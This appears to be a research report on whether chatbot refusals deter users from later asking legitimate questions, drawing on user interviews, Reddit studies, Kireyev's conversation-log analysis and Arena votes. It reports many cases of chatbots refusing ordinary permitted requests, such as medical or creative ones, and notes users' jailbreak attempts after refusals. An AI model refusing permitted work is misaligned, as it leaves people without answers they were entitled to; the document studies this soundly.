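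Social media users guess in much the same way. For *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and showed them alternative versions of their News Feed selections. They counted ten folk theories about how Facebook chose posts. Some people thought it favoured the friends they interacted with most, some thought it balanced different kinds of posts, and some thought the choice was random. At one time most users did not know that Facebook left anything out. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) notes that some were angry when researchers showed them the missing posts, and that users made concrete plans based on imprecise theories.

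DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 to learn where such theories come from (*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, 2018). Each participant arranged cards to show how they thought Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decided who would see their posts. The interviewers then offered extra cards, such as location or time of posting, to see whether the participant would change the arrangement. About 25 of the 28 relied at least partly on what they had seen the platform do, and half also drew on friends or the media. Seventeen readily revised their theories, while eight held rigid ones that they had mostly built alone from their own observations.

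That last finding is a little worrying when applied to chatbots. Instagram users can ask a friend whether a post appeared, but chatbot users see only their own conversations, so they may be more likely to settle on a rigid theory. The evidence for this is weak, though, because it comes from eight young people talking about social media.

Advice from others has drawbacks too. The participants who relied only on outside information all had below-average web skills, and they mostly tried to avoid trouble. One, who had enjoyed tagging friends in Facebook posts, tagged less and tightened the privacy settings after a friend phoned to complain about who could see the tags. The friend was right, but a cautious person may respond the same way to a false warning. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) lists "algorithmic gossip" among the usual sources of folk theories and notes that the theories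 are often inaccurate. People can also hold several competing theories at once and be too confident in wrong ones, according to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026).

People can react to a rumour about a system that doesn't exist. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter would start ranking tweets by relevance instead of showing them in order of time. Within five days, people had posted 102,827 original English-language tweets under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) classified about 10,000 of them by hand and the rest by software. In the hand-classified set, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive. Only 23% contained any theory of what the new algorithm would do, and most of those theories were vague. Evidently, people could object to the change without understanding it.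 A false story that a chatbot reports its users to the police could spread in the same way. But complaining on Twitter is easy, and the study did not measure whether anyone left the site or posted less.

Folk theories of moderation can also change people's vocabulary. Some TikTok users write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex" because they think the app hides posts that contain the ordinary words. This coded vocabulary is called algospeak. Many users also suspect shadowbanning, in which a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without telling them. The suspicion is hard to disprove, because a shadowbanned video and a dull one both get few views. Nadia Karizat and colleagues described TikTok users who believed that the app suppressed posts connected with certain social identities, and who resisted by changing how they used it.

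Algospeak is a mild form of self-censorship, since the audience usually still understands the message. It might cause more problems for a chatbot user. If the nurse replaces "opioid" and "maximum dose" with hints, the model may misinterpret her question or give a vaguer answer, and the question may look more suspicious.

### How chance can make a false theory look true

Suppose a chatbot refuses a particular question half the time, at random, however the user words it. If 1,000 nurses ask, about 500 get a refusal. Each of them removes the word she suspects and tries again, and about 250 get an answer, which looks like good evidence that the word was the trigger even though it wasn't. To discover the mistake, a nurse would have to put the word back and ask several more times, but she already has her answer and no reason to experiment, so she may avoid a harmless word for years.

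The false theory might still help her. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* cites an experiment in which people felt more satisfied with a news feed after they received controls that did nothing. A nurse who thinks she knows the right phrasing may likewise keep asking after a refusal that would make another nurse quit. This belief would also help the user in the earlier example, who stops asking once her estimate of the answer rate falls too low, because she would blame the refusal on her wording and not on the topic.

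### What Reddit users blame

Gao and colleagues, whose study of moderation policies showed that providers disclose little about enforcement, also examined what users say about it. In October 2024 they searched seven Reddit communities devoted to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E. They found 1,123 posts, with 33,465 comments, about moderation of creative work such as stories and pictures. They then closely analysed a random sample of 130 posts and their 3,839 comments.

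The users offered at least four explanations for refusals that seemed unjustified. Each would give the nurse a reason to do something different.

| What users blamed | Example from Reddit | What the nurse might do if she believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned words | A request for a portrait failed because it contained "headshot" | Reword the question |
| Chance | Harmless words happened to produce a picture that the filter caught | Send the same question again |
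| The user's history | ChatGPT kept refusing friends who tried to break it but let 95% of the writer's own attempts through | Avoid anything borderline, or open another account |
| The developers' bias | The filter blocked the names of Elon Musk and Joe Rogan but allowed other celebrities | Try another company's chatbot |

The theory that moderation depends on a user's history seems the most likely to keep people from asking. If the nurse believes that each borderline question could make the chatbot more likely to refuse her later, she has a reason to ask only the ones that matter. One DALL-E user imagined a harsher system, in which a hidden counter added up "bad" prompts until it triggered a ban.

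Some of these theories have better support than others. Chance plays a part, since GPT-4.1 treated a single Wikipedia page inconsistently. Wording matters too, but the filters researchers have tested score whole passages, so a word that triggers a filter in one sentence may not in another. Providers do penalise some accounts for repeated violations, but the Reddit user's comparison with his friends doesn't show that ChatGPT treats the same request differently depending on who sends it, because his friends were probably sending worse requests. A few celebrities' names are also too little evidence to establish a developer's motives.

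Some complaints may have had little to do with moderation. Users objected that chatbots made their stories bland or cheerful and avoided debatable subjects. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to training that steers models towards widely accepted opinions. A writer who mistakes that style for a content rule may stop asking for dark plots that the chatbot would have written.

Asking the chatbot for the reason seldom helped. One user requested four pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter blocked one of them. ChatGPT said it didn't know why. Gemini refused to write a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps, saying this could be dangerous and was a job for a professional. Another user warned that ChatGPT would "just make up something based on the prompt" if asked to explain.

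Some users reworded refused requests, and one complained that finding the offending words could take ten attempts and use up most of a message allowance. Others discussed jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions. A user whom OpenAI had banned over DALL-E prompts waited five months to get the account back. A Midjourney user who had been mistakenly blocked many times didn't contact support because it took too much time and effort. The findings include no one who took a refused request to a rival tool, though users who did so may have had little reason to post about it.

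One comment describes a chilling effect almost exactly. A former DALL-E user who had received "too many warnings for nothing" described thinking of something to try, "becoming afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not trying anything". The user eventually stopped using the tool. The user held back requests out of fear of warnings, not just annoyance at being refused, which fits the earlier argument that a warning should deter people more than a bare refusal.

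This study doesn't show how common such experiences are, because Gao and colleagues did not count how many people held each theory or chose each response. They also looked only at creative work, and a nurse with an urgent factual question may be more persistent than someone who wants a picture. Reddit attracts people with complaints, although users of three of the six tools praised moderation for blocking things such as fake pornography. For missing requests, a more important bias is that most people who lose interest in a chatbot probably leave its forums as well. The former DALL-E user's testimony is valuable partly because people who quit seldom stay to explain why.

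### Refusals in conversations about mental health

A person who is confiding in a chatbot may take a refusal much more personally. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused by a chatbot.

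In the survey, users and professionals rated the psychological effect of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users averaged 3.64 and professionals averaged 4.07, both near the midpoint of 4. Across both groups, people expected the effects to be worse in the first few hours (3.49) than over days or months (4.07). Most of the examples came from bad experiences described in news reports and on Reddit, so ordinary refusals might have scored better.

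In the interviews, one woman said she felt shame the first time the chatbot told her it couldn't discuss something. Another participant, who had been using ChatGPT as a spiritual guide, was considering ritual uses of a prayer when it told her it could not break curses for her, which she had not asked it to do. She found the deflections insulting and blamed them on "Western normative frameworks". Her explanation is a folk theory, much like the Reddit users' suspicion of biased developers. It may be partly right, but the chatbot gave her no way to check.

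A third participant mentioned to a chatbot that a single drink now made him more tired than several had when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He had previously found it easier to be honest with a chatbot than with a person, but after the refusal, he said, "you're not sure what they're gonna use the information for". The reply hadn't mentioned data or monitoring. He inferred from the refusal that the company was no longer on his side, which made him worry about his privacy. Inferences like this could make a harmless refusal frightening, though this is one man's account.

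The woman who had felt ashamed still preferred open refusals to disguised ones, which she called "camouflaged". She thought disguised refusals might seem gentler to newcomers, but she had learned to recognise the stock phrases inside an apparently normal reply. With an open refusal, she at least knew that something she had said was "tripping the system". Her preference makes sense if she wants to learn what the chatbot will discuss, since she can't learn from a refusal she doesn't notice. Experiments on refusal wording are a better guide than her account to what most people prefer.

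Afterwards, the woman with questions about prayer moved to Gemini, which gave her some guidance but didn't go as deep as she wanted. Another participant eventually decided that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help.

One man came to think that the refusal had been right. When ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek help, he was angry and sad, and felt as if he were losing a friend. He later wished he had listened sooner, a change of mind that an interview that evening would have missed. He could act on the advice because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The same referral would not have helped the woman who preferred open refusals, because she avoided the 988 crisis line for fear that it would trace her location or send the police.

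A professional described a similar problem in human therapy. When she has to report that a client intends suicide, the client often thinks, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything." She can try to rebuild trust in later sessions, but a chatbot can't if the user doesn't return. This suggests that reports to the authorities could discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, even when each report is justified. The analogy is limited, however, because her clients know who reported them and why.

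Tang and colleagues cannot say how often refusals put people off, which was not the aim of their study, because their participants volunteered. Someone who had given up on chatbots after one bad experience would be less likely to sign up for a study about using them.

### Fear of moderation and fear of exposure

People also avoid asking chatbots some questions for reasons unrelated to refusals. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women and four non-binary people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Fifteen of the 18 felt comfortable or neutral about asking such questions in general. Many didn't consider questions about menopause or contraception especially sensitive, some trusted the company, and others had resigned themselves to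 losing their privacy.

With abortion, by contrast, nine participants worried that the government might obtain or monitor their conversations. Some thought that certain words, combined with the user's location, would trigger an alert. One woman in Texas imagined a system that used her internet address to report that someone there was "looking up this information". Six of the nine people in states with bans avoided chatbots for abortion questions mainly because of the legal risk, while two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five would use a chatbot for such questions and four would not. The difference between the two groups of states is plausible, but the researchers chose a small, varied group of participants, so the proportions are weak evidence about the country as a whole.

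The alert theory is partly right. Providers do scan messages automatically, and they must normally hand over records if they receive a valid subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. But Kaleva and colleagues found no evidence that popular chatbots proactively monitor users for the government. A woman who confuses these two risks might hide her location, which would do little to protect her from a subpoena if her account contained her name.

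A few people expected a chatbot to avoid questions about abortion by telling them to see a doctor, even where abortion is legal, and one wondered whether ChatGPT censored its answers state by state. Anyone who held back for this reason would have done so because asking seemed pointless, not out of fear.

The plainest example of an unsent question came from a 29-year-old woman in Tennessee, who wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but did not, "because I didn't want to share that". She was guarding personal information and did not mention moderation, so this is not strictly a case of moderation deterring a question. She rated her concern about privacy at 2 out of 10. A participant in Virginia who rated theirs at 9 did ask about period cramps, but from a separate account, in a private browser window and through a VPN, which hides a user's internet address. That participant had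 a technical background and knew how to ask more safely. A general question about privacy would have classed the woman who kept silent as relaxed and the participant who asked as fearful.

One way to separate these motives is to imagine a chatbot that never refuses, warns or reports anyone but keeps every conversation. The former DALL-E user would probably return to it. The woman in Tennessee would still keep her question about miscarriage to herself, and a person who fears a subpoena would be no safer. Someone who fears an automatic alert to the police would feel some relief, because that fear is about both moderation and the law. So clearer content rules could help the former DALL-E user, but the others would need the company to store less data or the law to protect them better.

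Enough users worry about their data to distort a count of the questions people withhold because of moderation. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) used software to find 30,240 posts about security or privacy among some 2.5 million from Reddit's main ChatGPT community between December 2022 and July 2024. These were only 1.2% of the posts, but the community discusses everything from jokes to programming. Of the security and privacy posts, 43.7% were about what data the companies collect, 22.5% about how they use it and 9.5% about how long they keep it. Some users limited what they told the chatbot because of these worries. They would all answer yes to a survey that simply asked whether they had ever kept a question from a chatbot, but their answers would not be evidence about refusals.

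### What people tell a chatbot and nobody else

Large surveys suggest that many people confide in chatbots freely. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. About 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of all adults, 18% used them to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about, or roughly half of those who used chatbots for health.

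Of the same health users, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable telling a chatbot personal health information, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. Discomfort doesn't reliably show whether people hold back questions, because someone who feels uneasy may type the question anyway, or ask a general one and leave out their age and symptoms, as several of Kaleva and colleagues' participants did. Pew also asked only people who already used chatbots for health, so it would have missed anyone who stayed away because of fear or an early refusal.

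DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, from the same month, found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Among self-described AI enthusiasts, the figure was 56%. The Pew figures are more reliable, because DuckDuckGo promotes its own search and chat services as private and did not weight its online sample of 1,944 adults. Still, both surveys indicate that the lack of an audience encourages people to ask chatbots questions they would otherwise be too embarrassed to ask.

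This could easily outweigh any chilling effect in the total number of sensitive questions people ask, but moderation could still have done harm. A man who asks a chatbot 20 embarrassing questions he would never ask a doctor, then holds back the next one after a refusal, is better off than he was without the chatbot but has still lost an answer. He may also lose more than the nurse does, because she can ask a pharmacist, while he went to the chatbot to avoid asking a person.

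Neither survey shows whether people held back because of a refusal. DuckDuckGo found that only 25% of its respondents knew that courts or law enforcement can subpoena chats, and 43% knew none of six basic facts about how companies store, review and disclose them. Most people are therefore unlikely to withhold questions because of subpoenas in particular, although some may have a vaguer fear that the authorities are watching. If they learned of the risk from a widely reported court case, they might start holding back even if no chatbot had changed its rules.

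## Do refusals change what chatbot users go on to ask?

A refusal makes some people leave a conversation they would otherwise have continued. Researchers have measured this effect, but apparently nobody has followed the same users for weeks to see whether refusals change what they ask later.

The closest evidence comes from *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026), a study of 354,127 conversations with 15 AI models. Refusal aversion is users' tendency to stop after a refusal.

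### The same request, refused and answered

Comparing everyone who got a refusal with everyone who got an answer would exaggerate the effect of refusals. Most refusals are of risky prompts, and people who send those tend to leave early even when they get an answer. Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked, the difference shrank to about 3 points.

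The adjustment relies on the randomness in models' replies, which can lead the same model to refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Two conversations with Vicuna-13b, another early open chatbot, began with the same request for a violent gangster's speech. The model refused in one and the user left, but in the other it complied and the user sent another message. One pair proves little, but if chance alone decides which of many such users get a refusal, comparing them is almost as good as running an experiment.

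The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains about a million, recorded between April and August 2023 on a research website where visitors could choose among many models. WildChat contains about 4.7 million, from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. Kireyev analysed English conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Harmless messages score almost zero, so this low threshold picks out messages with any real sign of risk. An AI model then judged whether the first reply was a refusal. The outcome was re-engagement, defined as the user sending a second message in the same conversation.

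One way to estimate the effect is matching, which pairs each refused prompt with a very similar one that the model answered. A program turns every prompt into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, so it can detect similar prompts even when their wording differs. Matching is easy to understand, but it discards every conversation without a close match.

The main results therefore come from doubly robust estimation, which uses all the risky conversations. One model, fitted to the answered prompts, predicts how likely refused users would have been to continue if the chatbot had answered them. A second model predicts how likely the chatbot was to refuse each prompt. Kireyev uses the second model to give extra weight to answered prompts that resemble refused ones, and corrects the first model for its errors on those prompts. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, the result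 is right if either model is right.

For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for a story in which a character from Disney's *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin. The chatbot refused nine times and complied once. For one of the refused users, the first model predicted a 29% chance of continuing if the chatbot had answered. That user left, which counts towards a loss. But the user who got the story also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing. In this method, that outcome counts as evidence that the predictions were too high, and it lowers the estimated loss.

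Both approaches assume that when prompts look the same to the program, only chance determines which ones are refused. This assumption could fail if the chatbot reacted to a jailbreak phrase that the program missed, since people who use such phrases may also be unusually persistent. For six of the 13 most precise results, a hidden difference like this would overturn the matched comparison only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal.

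### How many users left

Kireyev tested some models on two sets of conversations, which gave 19 combinations of model and dataset. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. Refusals clearly reduced re-engagement in seven of these, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and had no clear effect in the other six. The table lists the seven reductions. Its second and third columns are approximate values derived from other figures in the study.

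| Model and dataset | Would have continued after an answer | Continued after the refusal | Loss in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky sample) | 34% | 17% | 17.4 (6.5 to 28.3) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky sample) | 28% | 14% | 13.4 (7.1 to 19.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky sample) | 31% | 21% | 9.8 (4.9 to 14.8) |
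| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | 30% | 18% | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.0) |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | 30% | 22% | 7.1 (1.4 to 12.7) |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general sample) | 18% | 10% | 7.6 (2.7 to 12.6) |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky sample) | 10% | 7% | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) |

Most of these users would have stopped even after an answer. Of those who would have continued, between about a quarter and a half left because of the refusal. This doesn't necessarily mean they felt discouraged, because answers also prompt new questions. If the hospice nurse learns an opioid's maximum dose, she may want to know how to adjust it for a patient with kidney disease, but a refusal gives her nothing to follow up.

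The loss per refusal shrank from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points over the three dated versions of GPT-4. The intervals overlap heavily, and each version served a different mix of people in different months, so this is only weak evidence that people found the later refusals less off-putting. Even if the loss per refusal did shrink, the total loss may not have, because the November 2023 version refused 42% of the riskiest prompts, compared with 11% for the March version.

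GPT-4o's refusals reduced the share of users who continued by 7.6 percentage points in WildChat's general sample and 2.9 in its risky sample. Kireyev analysed only prompts above the moderation threshold in both, but the general sample began as ordinary traffic, while the other deliberately collected risky prompts. Fewer users in the risky sample would have continued without a refusal. As a share of those who would have, the losses were closer, at about 42% in the general sample and 29% in the risky one. Kireyev takes the gap as evidence that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is using the model, and warns against ranking models across different samples.

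Refusals may have had a sizeable effect even where the results are unclear. For GPT-4o-mini in the risky sample, the data fit anything from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 1.8. For GPT-4.1-mini, a loss of more than 0.7 points is unlikely, but only about 2% of its users would have continued after an answer. Many of those users may have been scripts that send one prompt and move on, whatever the reply. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that WildChat's later data contain huge numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for jobs such as translation. They excluded everything from September 2024 onwards for this reason, and the GPT-4.1-mini conversations date from April to July 2025.

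Llama-13b, which had no safety training, showed no effect either. This fits with people reacting specifically to safety refusals, but it is hard to tell what counts as a refusal from such a model. When Kireyev relabelled the replies with a second AI judge, Llama-13b showed a small but clear loss of 2.4 points. Six of the seven losses in the table remained under the second judge's labels, but the loss for Vicuna-13b fell to 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

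### What people do after a refusal

Most users who stayed kept trying to get what the chatbot had refused. Kireyev had an AI model classify their next messages. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried jailbreak tactics such as role play or threats. About 10% changed the subject and 8% complained. After an answer, only 6.5% of follow-up messages used jailbreak tactics and 1% were complaints. Users who stayed were therefore not necessarily satisfied. The nurse would count as one of them even if she reworded her question, got a second refusal and gave up.

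Persistence also explains the one result that seems to show refusals keeping people in a conversation. Users in the risky WildChat sample were an estimated 8.2 percentage points more likely to send another message after GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a request. But 41% of these messages were empty, which makes the model try again, and it often then produced what it had just refused. Of the messages with text, 78% retried or escalated the request. This model's refusals were typically one short sentence, so people could quickly see that they had to try again. The estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from a 5.9-point decrease to a 22.2-point increase, because the same people sent many of the prompts. When Kireyev matched only prompts from different users, the increase shrank to 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.

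Someone who leaves has not necessarily given up either. If the nurse closes the chat and pastes her question into a new one, she counts as lost in the study. Kireyev gives an example in which someone at a single internet address sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt about a Second World War game twice in one month. The user left when the model refused and continued when it answered. If the refusal came first, getting an answer took little more effort than opening another chat. In that sample, 93% of conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once, so such retries could be common. Other users may have taken their question to a search engine. The measured loss therefore includes questions that people asked again or took elsewhere, as well as those they abandoned.

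### Refusals and users that the study misses

The method works only if a model answers some of the prompts it might refuse. A chatbot that refused every question about maximum doses would provide no comparison. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and the statistical model put the chance of a refusal above 90% for nearly half of them. Its estimated loss was 24.5 points, larger than any in the table, but Kireyev left it out of the main results because the interval was 23 points wide. The method is well suited to studying unpredictable refusals, but it can't show whether they discourage users more than consistent ones do. It may also be least informative about the strictest models, whose users encounter the most refusals.

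The results also don't separate legitimate requests from those a chatbot should refuse. The risky prompts include jailbreak attempts and requests for abuse as well as harmless fiction, and when a user gives up on an abusive request, no legitimate question is lost. A plainly worded question about opioid doses might not score high enough to enter the data. The effect on legitimate users could be larger, because an undeserved refusal is more surprising, or smaller, because they may be more willing to explain themselves.

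The models are also old. The newest, GPT-4.1-mini, came out in April 2025, and the LMSYS conversations all date from 2023. Today's chatbots more often give a partial answer or pass the question to another model, and users may react differently to that. Kireyev describes visitors to both websites as leaning towards enthusiasts and testers, and advises against applying the figures to consumer products. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Refusals probably deter people who experiment with chatbots for fun less than they deter occasional users.

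Finally, the study measures only what happens straight after the first reply. It doesn't track users across conversations, so it can't show whether they avoided the topic or ever came back.

### Votes and ratings

People dislike refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor sends a prompt, sees replies from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. Both replies respond to the same prompt, so an awkward prompt can't explain that last figure.

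Visitors were more forgiving of a refusal when the request was plainly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. Answers with an ethical caveat won 38% of the time, slightly more often than ordinary answers, so people seem to object to losing the answer rather than to the caveat. That comparison is less reliable because the prompts that get caveats differ from those that get ordinary answers.

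*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on repeated refusals with 599 people. Each participant rated 18 replies, including true answers, false answers and, for most groups, refusals. People preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining refusals improved satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The refusals were worded as inability rather than unwillingness, so people might react differently to a safety refusal.

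A vote or a rating doesn't show what someone will ask next. Pasch excluded conversations with more than one prompt, and Nahar and colleagues chose the questions, so their participants couldn't drop a subject. A visitor to Chatbot Arena also has little reason to take a refusal personally. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot refused to help during an online conflict, despite knowing that it was only a machine with safety rules. A refusal may hurt someone who turns to the same chatbot every evening more than someone comparing two models.

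Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, model what people decide to ask. They assumed that people pick the option they value most, and used comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate those values with a discrete choice model. In their model, the chance of a refusal can affect both which AI model people use and whether they send a risky prompt. A legitimate prompt that someone doesn't send for this reason would be a missing request.

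The results suggest that strict moderation displaces some risky prompts to other models. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for these prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that if every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones. But people on LMArena compare replies to prompts they have already sent. Nobody observed which prompts they decided against sending, so any estimate of those depends on the study's modelling assumptions.

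### Following the same users for months

Li and colleagues' 2020 study of a banking chatbot, cited by Kireyev, found that about 45% of customers who left for good did so after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. These failures were not refusals. The percentages also count only customers who left, so they don't show how many met a failure and stayed. If 1,000 customers met a first failure, the 45% figure would be the same whether 45 left at once and 55 after later failures, or 450 left at once and 550 later.

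Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Bing Copilot users between April and September 2024 and found that their habits changed very little. Copilot's users as a group moved towards more complex tasks, but mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Individuals narrowed their use somewhat, with about 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. Refusals could have contributed to this, but the study did not test their effect, and people may also have learned what Copilot did well and stuck to it.

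Hicke and Tomlinson's data would probably have hidden any chilling effect. They sorted conversations into 30 broad subjects, so a nurse who stopped asking about opioids but still asked about diets might not appear to have changed. When comparing early with late behaviour, they left out anyone active on fewer than four days, which excludes people who quit after a bad start. Heavy users did complete more of their tasks from the beginning, which would fit with early success keeping people coming back. But Hicke and Tomlinson think heavy users were mostly different to begin with, and their measure of completion was rough. Two people who checked a sample of conversations agreed on only 62% of them.

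Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) report in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that WildChat users settled into habits even faster. Most of the 7,955 people they studied had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations. This evidently didn't stop regular users from bringing new kinds of task, which they did at a steady rate of about 65 per 100 conversations.

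The same study offers some support for the idea that a new model gives people a reason to try again. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing more. People who experimented more with phrasing at the start also used the site for longer. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that one caused the other, and curious people may do both. They too excluded users with three conversations or fewer.

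WildChat is a poor source for tracking people over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation, and that just 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Many of the others may have kept using it, because WildChat identifies people by a scrambled version of their internet address, so someone who moves from home to work can appear as two users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* also introduces another collection, InVivoGPT, whose participants were active for an average of 714 days. That is long enough to see whether someone dropped a topic, but the entry requirements excluded people who gave up on ChatGPT early.

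### From a refusal to lasting avoidance

Several things must happen before a refusal causes lasting avoidance, and researchers have measured only the first two in chatbot users.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The user dislikes the refusal | Measured, through votes by Pasch and ratings by Nahar and colleagues |
| The user leaves the conversation | Measured for several older models by Kireyev |
| The user drops the question instead of asking again or elsewhere | Not measured |
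| The user expects the chatbot to refuse similar questions | Inferred from mathematical models and from learning experiments without chatbots |
| The user avoids the topic in later conversations | Inferred, with support from a few users' own accounts |
| The user still avoids it after the chatbot becomes more lenient | Inferred, partly from Beijing students who ignored foreign news after they gained access to it |

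The steps that have been measured don't always lead to the later ones. A user can dislike a refusal, close the chat and return the next day with the same habits, much as Facebook users soon resumed commenting after a deletion. The many retries in Kireyev's data show that plenty of people, at least among enthusiasts, don't give up easily. But the long-term studies aren't evidence that lasting avoidance is rare, because they didn't measure it and left out many of the people most likely to show it.

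## How could requests that were never sent be detected?

A chatbot's refusal rate can fall simply because users have stopped asking. Suppose people have 10,000 legitimate requests for a chatbot each month. Half are on sensitive topics such as opioid doses, and the chatbot refuses 30% of these. It refuses 2% of the other half. Discouraged users then send 40% fewer requests on the sensitive topics.

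| | Sensitive requests sent | Refusals | Other requests sent | Refusals | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 100 | 16% |
| After | 3,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 100 | 12.5% |

The company has not changed its policy, but an executive could easily read the lower rate as progress. Users have held back 2,000 legitimate requests, and the chatbot would have answered 1,400 of them.

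Reporting the refusal rate for each topic separately would expose the problem here, because the rate for sensitive topics is still 30%. That won't always work, since people are likely to drop the questions they most expect the chatbot to refuse. Suppose half of the 5,000 sensitive requests sound risky, and the chatbot refuses 50% of those and 10% of the rest. If all 2,000 missing requests are risky-sounding, the refusal rate for sensitive topics falls from 30% to about 17%.

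A fixed set of test prompts, like the Wikipedia pages that Dai and colleagues use in AI Watchman, avoids this problem because discouraged users can't affect the results. But it also can't show what users do. Research on internet censorship has a similar gap. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) counts self-censorship as a form of censorship but concentrates on blocking within networks.

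### What published usage data leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish studies of what people ask their chatbots, based on samples of sent requests. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers July 2024 to September 2026 and includes only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. For an earlier release, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month and used software to sort them into seven broad topics. The hospice nurse's question about a maximum dose might fall under "seeking information", along with questions about recipes and shopping.

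Even with finer topics, the sample would be too small for her question. If one message in 10,000 is about opioid doses, the sample would contain about ten a month. A 40% fall would leave six, and a drop of that size could easily happen by chance.

The sample also leaves out some of the people most likely to hold back requests. OpenAI (2026) said in February that it excludes users who opted out of letting the company train models on their data. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* adds that the company removed deleted conversations and everything from banned or deactivated accounts. People who worry about their records are presumably more likely to opt out or delete a chat.

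Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day for the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Earlier editions each covered a single week. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Daily samples could also reveal a sharp fall in questions about a common sensitive topic.

Missing requests are harder to detect when the topic is rare. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company's analysis tool drops any group of conversations with too few chats or accounts. A topic that most people have given up on could therefore disappear from the results.

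Researchers could look for missing requests in at least six other ways.

### Follow users after a chance refusal

Kireyev used chance differences in a model's replies to measure whether users sent another message. A provider could extend this to later conversations by counting how many people return to a sensitive topic within 30 days of first asking about it, and comparing those who happened to get a refusal with those who got an answer.

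Researchers could look for unsent requests by comparing how often users return to a topic after a refusal with how often others return after an answer. They would need account records that link each person's conversations and show the date and topic of each one. A lower return rate after refusals would indicate a chilling effect, especially if the two groups asked about other topics equally often.

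The study should count users as returning only if they ask a new question on the topic, perhaps starting the next day. If retries counted, the nurse could "return" by resending her question a minute after a refusal, and refusals would look as if they encouraged people to ask. If her retry succeeds, she should still stay in the refused group. Moving her would leave that group with only the people who gave up or whose retries failed, so chance alone would no longer determine who was in each group.

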